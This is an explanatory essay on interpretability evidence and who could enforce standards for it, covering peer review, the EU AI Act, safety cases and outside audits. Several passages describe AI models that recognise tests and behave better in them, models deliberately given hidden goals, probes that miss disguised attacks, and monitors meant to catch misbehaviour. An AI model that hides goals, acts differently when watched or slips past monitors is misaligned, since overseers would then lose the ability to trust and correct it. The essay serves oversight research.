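A well-designed task can show whether a probe detects attacks or only security vocabulary. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. The selected probe flagged 91.4% of short attacks but only 6.7% of short harmless security questions, so it is not just detecting vocabulary. However, it flagged only 0.7% of ordinary requests, so security terms may still influence it.

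Both sides cite the poor performance of SAE-based probes on new kinds of data. The DeepMind team took it as a reason to put fewer resources into SAEs. Joshi and colleagues argue that the training data did not determine which features should generalise. They also argue that identifying what a representation contains would make such failures predictable and show which assumption to check.

The averaging probe gives their argument only limited support. Its failure on long prompts was predictable from the formula, and fixing it did not require a better account of Gemini's internals. The attacks disguised in a narrative are a stronger case for understanding what a probe detects. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them, and we cannot tell from this number alone which features of the disguise caused the misses or how the probe would do against a different disguise.

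Joshi and colleagues accept that how much researchers need to identify also depends on the task. A yes-or-no classifier needs a representation in which the two classes remain linearly separable. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires more, because researchers have to isolate the element they want to change.

A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that judging interpretability against simpler methods favours whatever wins the comparison, whether or not it produces understanding. It particularly criticises translating activations into text, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and the translating model can make things up. Nanda and colleagues can answer the general objection by choosing tasks that test predictions about the model. The criticism of translation is harder to answer with a benchmark score, because a monitor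 could raise useful alarms while giving false reasons for them.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worries that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be used for. That is a reason to fund some open-ended research, but the resulting claims still need testing.

### Detectors and hidden goals

If a developer claims only that a probe catches at least 90% of attacks in short prompts, a test of practical usefulness is enough, as long as the test prompts resemble the ones users send. The claim can be true whether or not Gemini itself uses the information the probe reads.

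The 8% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to interpret, though it was a useful warning because the original tests had found nothing. For the figure to show how the model would behave when it did not recognise a test, the subtracted direction must have represented that recognition and little else. If the direction also contained something related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. So even their main example of usefulness depends partly on a claim about what a direction represents.

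Usefulness works least well as a test of the claim that a model has no hidden goal. The usual proxy is to audit a model that researchers have deliberately given such a goal. In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, other researchers had to find the goal without being told what it was. Nanda and colleagues value this work but doubt that the methods would succeed on a real case, because the auditors' data included suspicious documents used to train the model. Some successful audits were therefore little more than a sophisticated text search.

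Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since reduced that concern. On an automated benchmark, AI agents that could read activations translated into text were better than the baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and they could succeed without its training data. However, Szablewski and colleagues found that the way such models are trained can make their behaviour unrealistically easy to discover.

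Suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 10% chance a model has a hidden goal, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 80% of hidden goals, a negative result lowers the chance to 2.2%. If it finds 80% of planted goals but only 10% of real ones, a negative result lowers the chance only to 9.1%. More successes on planted goals would not show which figure applies.

Better interpretability may not settle the question soon. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, would rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing of behaviour to assess a model's risk in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as situations become more adversarial.

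Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on four kinds of evidence to conclude that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training these models received, and an alignment assessment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also considers what would happen if its conclusion were wrong, and Anthropic judges it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm would be mitigated in that case.

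## Who could set and enforce standards in research publishing

A researcher who finds something inside a model can publish it the same day without anyone else checking it. Much interpretability research appears this way, and peer review, when it happens, applies only general rules about evidence. To enforce a standard, someone would have to make it a condition for something researchers want, such as publication, funding or access to a model.

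### Where results appear

The reference list of *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, gives a rough idea of where the field publishes. Of its roughly 50 entries on interpretability, 18 name a conference, workshop or journal, 16 are preprints, and 7 are posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work on AI safety. Most of the rest are company documents, essays and social media posts. Several of the preprints also appeared at conferences, so these counts understate how common peer review is.

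Preprints usually go on arXiv, whose moderators check that a submission is scholarly and on topic but do not peer-review it. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and decides who reads drafts before publication. Some of these articles include outside checks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), for example, includes comments and replications from researchers its authors invited to respond.

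On the forums, readers check posts after publication, through votes and comments, so the checking depends on who happens to read the post. These checks can be valuable. For example, a member of the causal scrubbing team explained in a comment why the team had lost confidence in interpretability, but someone who knows the method only from a citation would never see that comment.

Journals publish less of this work. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, asks its reviewers mainly whether the evidence supports the claims and puts less weight on how important the result is.

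### What the conferences require

Of the three largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS has the firmest rule. Every paper submitted in 2026 had to include a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, and NeurIPS rejects papers that lack one without reviewing them. But it tells reviewers that answering "no" to some of the questions is typically not grounds for rejection, so on those questions authors generally only have to disclose what they skipped. ICML offers its checklist only as advice, and ICLR makes the reproducibility statement for its 2027 conference optional.

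NeurIPS and ICML both require reviewers to judge whether a paper's claims are well supported, and ICML also suggests checking whether the experiments test the hypotheses. A strict reviewer could use these instructions to demand most of what the proposed evidence standards require. But neither conference's reviewing guidelines include a rule specific to interpretability, so each reviewer decides whether, for example, a probe is enough to claim that a model "encodes" something.

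Page limits are a practical obstacle. ICML allows eight pages of main text and lets reviewers ignore the appendices. Lin and Liu want every causal paper to have a section on identification assumptions, but that section would take space from the results in the main text and might go unread in an appendix. The NeurIPS checklist doesn't count towards the page limit, so a question about assumptions would be easier to add there.

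The conferences are willing to punish authors, but mostly for things other than weak evidence. NeurIPS may reject the papers of authors who are grossly negligent as reviewers, and ICML has a similar rule. ICLR allows an author to submit at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. The other new policies it announced for 2027 concern co-authorship and the use of AI.

Correcting a published paper is harder than rejecting a submitted one. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that conferences have no robust process for correcting published work and should give critiques of it a prominent place. NeurIPS partly addressed this in 2026 by letting authors submit a paper as a negative result. The result has to be surprising and change how researchers approach an important question,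 so a refutation of a famous circuit might qualify, but one of an obscure circuit probably would not. A successful replication isn't a negative result, although someone may need one before relying on a claim. ICLR also has a track for blog posts, which may point out shortcomings in past work.

### Two accounts of the same network

Peer review can miss that an explanation is incomplete, even when the network is tiny. In 2023 and 2024, ICML accepted two accounts of the same kind of network, and Lan and colleagues open their paper with them.

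The network has one hidden layer and combines permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. For example, swapping the first and third items of 1 2 3 4 gives 3 2 1 4, and reversing that gives 4 1 2 3. Given two permutations, such as this swap and reversal, the network has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one and then the other. A list of five items has 120 possible answers.

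*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded, after checking with ablations, that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and chooses the answer that best fits the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also used causal experiments, but concluded that the neurons sort rearrangements into sets. One neuron might help show whether the answer puts a certain item in a certain position, and 25 such facts are enough to identify the answer. Stander, Yu and colleagues also reported that working out why the two accounts differed took extensive effort, so the conflict was in print before anyone resolved it.

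Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier papers had missed. In their main example, the matrices move five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space onto one another. If a neuron's input depends only on where one of these points lands, every rearrangement that sends the point there gives the neuron the same input. The neurons therefore show both the matrices Chughtai and colleagues had noticed and the sets Stander and colleagues had noticed.

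To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without running the network on every input:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the next best in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could reduce this lead.
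4. Count the inputs on which some of the lead must remain.

If the lead is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the network must give the right answer. If the network could reduce the lead by 7, the program can't guarantee anything for that input.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to almost perfect accuracy. The explanation based on sets couldn't guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any of them. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues say they understand only the other half. A failed guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, because the calculation may be too pessimistic.

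They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the explanation based on sets cannot describe, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. A reviewer who asked for causal evidence would have found it in both original papers, but it would not have shown that either explanation was incomplete.

Lan and colleagues blame the conflict on inconsistent methods and the lack of standard audits. Wu and colleagues put more weight on what both papers overlooked. An audit would have helped only if it included a test as demanding as Wu and colleagues' guarantees, which they adapted from work published in 2024, after both papers had appeared. The case therefore supports continued checking after publication more than a fixed list of tests before it.

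### A platform for continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose continued checking, supported by a public platform for results that are useful but too small for a paper, such as failed replications, criticisms and half-finished experiments. Many of these already exist, but they are scattered. For example, in a comment under a LessWrong post about the Mary and John circuit, a researcher reported that causal scrubbing recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. Lan and colleagues would like such questions to reach people who can answer them.

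Guidelines would come out of these discussions. Someone might propose that every circuit paper should include a certain test, and others would add experiments for or against the proposal. Professional auditors could then consult the arguments. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

The platform would also trace what each claim depends on, down to individual plots and assumptions. The claim that the Mary and John circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour would link to the decision to replace activations with their averages. Anyone following the claim would have been warned when Miller and colleagues showed how much the score depends on such decisions. AI agents could help trace these links, with people checking their work.

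Lan and colleagues answer several objections to standards. One is that practical results are proof enough. They reply that someone still has to define success and check that the benchmark resembles real use. Another objection is that the field changes too fast, but they expect broad methods such as activation patching to last, as good programming habits have outlasted particular tools.

Lan and colleagues are less convincing on incentives. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, so the platform would give them a public portfolio of reviews and replications, but this helps only if employers and universities value it. The platform has no community of users yet, and Lan and colleagues leave open who would govern the guidelines and how anyone could enforce them without stifling new ideas.

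### The precedent from microarrays

Biologists had a similar problem around 2000 with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Labs described their experiments in such different ways that others could not interpret or repeat them. Lan and colleagues cite, among other precedents, MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment), a list published in 2001 of what researchers should report.

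Journals gave the list its force. From December 2002, the Nature journals expected authors to put their microarray data in one of two public databases and supply the accession number, which an editor could easily check. Compliance was still poor. In 2009, Ioannidis and colleagues reported trying to repeat one analysis from each of 18 microarray papers that *Nature Genetics* had published in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six and could not reproduce ten, mainly because data were unavailable.

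MIAME was also limited to what researchers should report. It did not set how much evidence they needed, so a paper could comply fully and still reach the wrong conclusion. A similar rule for circuits would require authors to publish the list of components, the prompts, the type of ablation, the thresholds and the code in a common format. Lan and colleagues suggest nearly the same list. Such a rule would not have settled the dispute about permutations, but it would make re-analyses like those of Miller and colleagues much easier. The microarray experience suggests that someone should also check the files themselves, not just confirm that a link exists.

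### Who has leverage

No single group could enforce a standard across the whole field, because each one controls only part of what researchers need.

| Means of enforcement | Who controls it | Work it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists and review forms | Conferences and journals | Submitted papers | Reviewers have little time to check the answers |
| Replication | Independent groups | Work with public models and code | Nobody has to act on the result |
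| Conditions on grants | Funders | Funded projects, wherever they publish | Companies that pay for their own research are exempt |
| Internal review | Companies | Their own research, including on closed models | Outsiders can't see how strict it is |

Replication may be the cheapest place to start. In *zroe1's Shortform*, a LessWrong user reports trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers. The user calls one "mostly false" and says it looked good only because of a very specific evaluation, but doesn't name it, so readers can't verify the example. The user estimates that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. At that speed, one person working 1,800 hours a year could check between 72 and 180 papers. This is optimistic, since it leaves little time for writing up the results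 or asking the original researchers about missing details.

One commenter said they would probably donate at least $100,000 to an organisation that did this work. Another pointed out that many papers only partly replicate, and that whether this matters depends on what the papers claimed. A replication group would therefore need to judge a paper's wording as well as rerun its code.

Second Look Research now does some of this. In summer 2026 it ran a fellowship in which participants replicated AI safety papers, and it plans to repeat some of the experiments whenever a new model comes out. It can publish a failed replication, but it can't make the original researchers respond or make a conference attach a warning to the paper.

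Funders can intervene earlier than anyone else. They could pay for a replication as part of the original grant, or require researchers to pre-register their tests. They could also apply standards to work that appears only on a forum. The danger is that a few funders with similar views would decide what counts as good evidence for much of the independent research.

Companies have the most complete access to their own models. Lan and colleagues believe that studies from leading experts benefit from rigorous internal checks that most researchers lack. That may be true, but readers can't confirm it without knowing who did the checking and what they had the power to block. NeurIPS requires accepted papers to disclose funding and competing interests from the previous three years, so readers know when a company had a stake in the result. Articles on a company's own site don't have to meet that requirement.

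### Costs and blind spots

Researchers disagree about whether the field is mature enough for standards. Tan (2024) argues in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* that researchers may not yet have the concepts to understand what they observe. Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field does have a paradigm, contrary to the common view, but that this paradigm has entered a crisis and may soon give way to a new wave of research.

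Both views are reasons not to write today's methods into a rule. If a conference had set a standard for SAEs in early 2024, it might well have required a good reconstruction score, which the DeepMind team later found was a poor guide to whether an SAE was useful. But neither view is a reason to let authors leave out which ablation they used or how many hypotheses they tried, so rules about reporting can start now. Rules about how much evidence is enough should wait until someone has tested whether claims that meet them hold up more often.

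Box-ticking is a more serious risk. Both of the original papers on permutations could have ticked a box for causal evidence. It would be better to ask authors to name the strongest rival explanation and the experiment that distinguishes it from their own. Reviewers can judge a specific answer and easily spot an empty one. Answering would require few resources, but requirements to repeat an analysis under many settings could shut out groups with little computing power. A fair rule would therefore let researchers make a narrower claim on less evidence, for example about one model and one set of prompts.

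University researchers who study open models could easily comply with a rule that outsiders must be able to rerun the experiments, but a company would have to give someone access to a model it keeps private. Conferences may be reluctant to impose the rule, because they would lose some of the only research on the most capable models.

Even strict conference standards would not cover work that nobody submits, such as causal scrubbing, which appeared as a forum post. Conferences could cover some of this work indirectly by requiring authors who build on an unreviewed result to state whether anyone else has reproduced it. This requirement would affect what researchers cite, but not what a company says about its own model in a release document.

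## Interpretability evidence in regulation, outside evaluation and safety cases

Regulators, auditors and large customers could demand better evidence for claims about model internals than conferences do, because they control things that AI companies need, such as access to the European market or a government contract. The EU's AI Act already requires explanations of some AI systems, but not evidence about their internals.

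### What the AI Act asks for

The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone is likely to repay a loan. Three provisions could give companies a reason to use interpretability:

- **Annex IV, point 2(b).** The provider's technical documentation must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms".
- **Annex IV, point 2(e).** The provider must assess what human oversight the system needs. This includes technical measures that help deployers, the organisations using the system, to interpret its outputs.
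- **Article 86(1).** A person affected by certain decisions has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

None of these provisions requires a circuit, a probe or any other evidence about internals. The supplier of a lending system could describe the system's general logic by listing the information it receives and what its developers trained it to predict. Showing a loan officer how uncertain each score is might help the officer interpret it. A bank that tells an applicant that low income was the main reason for a refusal is making a causal claim, but it could test that claim by changing the income on the form and seeing whether the score changes.

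Mahale nevertheless calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for the technical documentation. This reads a lot into point 2(e), which Mahale quotes without its reference to deployers. The full wording, in the European Commission's *Annex 4*, is about helping deployers understand an output, not documenting how the network computed it.

The quality of circuit evidence still matters if a provider chooses to file it. The circuit claims in Mahale's study were too unstable to meet the proposed filing rule. Mahale also translated the circuits into simpler statements that would tell an affected person which part of the input mattered most. Even when only two statements were possible, 39.5% of pairs of analyses disagreed. If the same happened with a lending system, the reason an applicant received could depend on who ran the analysis. But the figure comes from GPT-2 small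 and sentences like the one about Mary and John, so it may not apply to lending.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The current dates are:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Annex IV documentation for the eight high-risk areas of use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
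| Annex IV documentation for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86(1) | 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect before 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, because it is not in the list of exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. However, the right it grants covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start later.

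Technical standards could fill in what the Act leaves open. A harmonised standard is a European standard published in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission in 2023 asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development, so no published harmonised standard explains how to meet the Act's transparency requirements or what evidence should support a claim about a model's internals.

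The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT. It points developers to a code of practice, though following the code does not give them the legal presumption that following standards would. The EU's AI Office gained new powers over these developers in July. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it can request information, run evaluations and order remedies. It can also fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. The AI Office could use these powers to obtain the evidence behind a claim, but it would still need a way to judge that evidence.

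### Claims about internals in a safety case

Developers also have to convince their own reviewers. A safety case argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use by dividing that claim into smaller ones and giving evidence for each. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

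Suppose a developer wants to show that its staff can safely use a new model. The safety case might rest on three claims:

1. The model rarely misbehaved in tests.
2. It behaves much the same when it doesn't think it is being tested.
3. If it does misbehave, monitors will catch it before it causes serious harm.

Evidence about internals could support the second claim or the third, but each needs a different kind. For the third, if the monitor is a probe, reviewers mainly need its error rates on realistic cases. The second claim is harder to support. The developer might suppress the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but would also have to show that the edit changed little else.

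One doubtful claim can limit the whole case. If reviewers put the probabilities of the three claims at 95%, 60% and 95%, the probability that all three are true cannot be higher than 60%, and it could be as low as 50%:

0.95 + 0.60 + 0.95 − 2 = 0.50

Additional ordinary tests that raised the first probability to 99% would not raise the upper limit. To raise it, the developer would have to improve the evidence about internals or rewrite the case so that it doesn't depend on the second claim. For example, if the monitors are good enough to prevent serious harm on their own, the case depends only on the third claim, at 95%. A reviewer who asks for better evidence about internals may get a safety case that no longer uses such evidence, which is a good outcome if the new argument is sound.

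Developers have already published evidence of this kind from model internals. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave causal evidence, which Anthropic reported in the model's system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used activations translated into text, supported by other methods. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports that the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview also included steering.

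In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis proposes two questions for safety evaluations: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? She gives the example of a biology test showing that treated cells contain less of a certain protein. Researchers might conclude that the treatment suppresses production of the protein, but the cells might instead be breaking it down faster. Likewise, a steering experiment measures how a model behaves after an edit. If a safety case uses that result to predict how the model behaves without the edit, it needs a further argument.

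### Access and evidence

Most outside evaluators cannot check such an argument because they cannot see the activations. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they often share one connection to the model, with a limit on requests. Through this kind of connection, they can send prompts and read answers but cannot run a patching experiment. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues object that the code does not define this term, and they propose levels of access. The third, white-box access, lets evaluators work with the model's internals.

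From 1 January 2028, a new Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits every year and publish summaries. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing organisation led by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, supported the law. AVERI's framework, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), sets out four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on secure access to information that companies do not publish. But a compliance audit checks whether a company met its obligations, so it would test a claim about a model's internals only if one of those obligations depended on the claim.

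Better access would not solve the whole problem. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, examines how to ensure useful results now that leading companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. An evaluator who can read every activation but uses a probe with unknown error rates still cannot say whether a model is deceptive. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, see an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

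Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about verification, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence first, by forming hypotheses about risk and finding different ways to test them.

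Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, for three reasons:

- Competing companies could learn which safety practices work. They mostly learn about each other's methods from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail.
- Scientists outside the companies could join the debate. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company employees do from faster progress.
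- Readers could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

This would suit claims about internals, since a reader with the data can look for rival explanations. However, full transparency is hard to achieve. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra cites limited staff time and the need to protect companies' intellectual property as obstacles. A second analyst would need the prompts and code to check a claim about a circuit.

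### The case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that regulators who demand too much evidence before acting will neglect some risks. Companies used such demands to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Casper and colleagues propose that the first rules focus on finding evidence, and they list 15 goals for those rules.

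This does not conflict much with Cotra's position. Both positions call for more evidence about risk now, and a government could require companies to produce it before anyone agrees on how much is enough. Apollo Research goes further on access to internals, arguing that outside evaluators already need white-box access because models can recognise tests and behave better in them. That argument is strong even though white-box methods are unsettled, since behavioural tests alone can't show how a model acts when it fails to recognise a test. But evaluators should treat what they find as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that a model is safe.

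The history of tobacco also suggests that the standard of evidence should depend on how a claim is used. Fairly weak evidence of deception can justify more tests, but a developer who cites evidence about internals to argue that tests are unnecessary should have to meet a higher standard, because an error could leave a dangerous model in use.

### What an outside body could demand now

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing laws on procurement and performance measurement give public bodies the authority to evaluate AI systems more rigorously, so governments may not need new laws to ask for better evidence. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, suggests that government buyers should require evidence of what was checked, how it was checked and how uncertain the result is. Taylor runs an AI company, so he may have a commercial interest in such rules, but the requirement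 is modest.

For a claim about internals, a regulator, buyer or safety reviewer could reasonably ask for four things:

1. **A precise claim.** The developer states what was measured, on which model and prompts, and which assumptions connect the result to the conclusion.
2. **A record of the analysis.** This includes the code, settings, thresholds and number of hypotheses the researchers tried.
3. **Re-analysis under other settings.** The outside body chooses them from a list that it fixed before seeing any results.
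4. **Access for a second analyst.** This person can work on the company's premises if the company won't release the model's parameters, and should not see the first analyst's conclusion until the end.

Checking a claim with only one more analysis would be a weak test. Two randomly chosen analyses in Mahale's study agreed 26.8% of the time, so a second analysis would have appeared to confirm the first in about a quarter of cases. An auditor could instead run the analysis with ten randomly chosen combinations of settings and accept a claim only if at least eight gave the same statement. In Mahale's study, the most common statement came from 41.1% of analyses, and a claim that unstable would pass about 2% of the time. A statement that 90% of possible analyses agreed on would pass 93% of the time.

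A standards body might prefer to prescribe one set of settings, but it could easily fix the wrong ones. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation and replacement sentences accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and the metric for only 0.7%. Yet fixing the metric reduced disagreement between the final statements far more than fixing the ablation did. The body would therefore have to test how each setting affects the statement a company files, not just the circuit. Prescribing settings could also lead analysts to agree on a wrong conclusion.

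Such checks would be hardest to afford for small companies, whose documentation duties the EU has just simplified. A fair rule would apply only when a company relies on a claim about a model's internals, so it could avoid the cost by using other evidence.

Even with all this, outside bodies could not yet check whether a stable claim about a large model is correct or confirm that a model has no hidden goal.

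These gaps also make it hard to decide who is qualified to do the checking. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that international standards organisations set methods for audits and that national authorities accredit evaluators. An authority could test candidates on small networks with planted circuits or on models trained to misbehave. But these tests may be much easier than a real audit, so passing would show only that an evaluator can use the methods competently.
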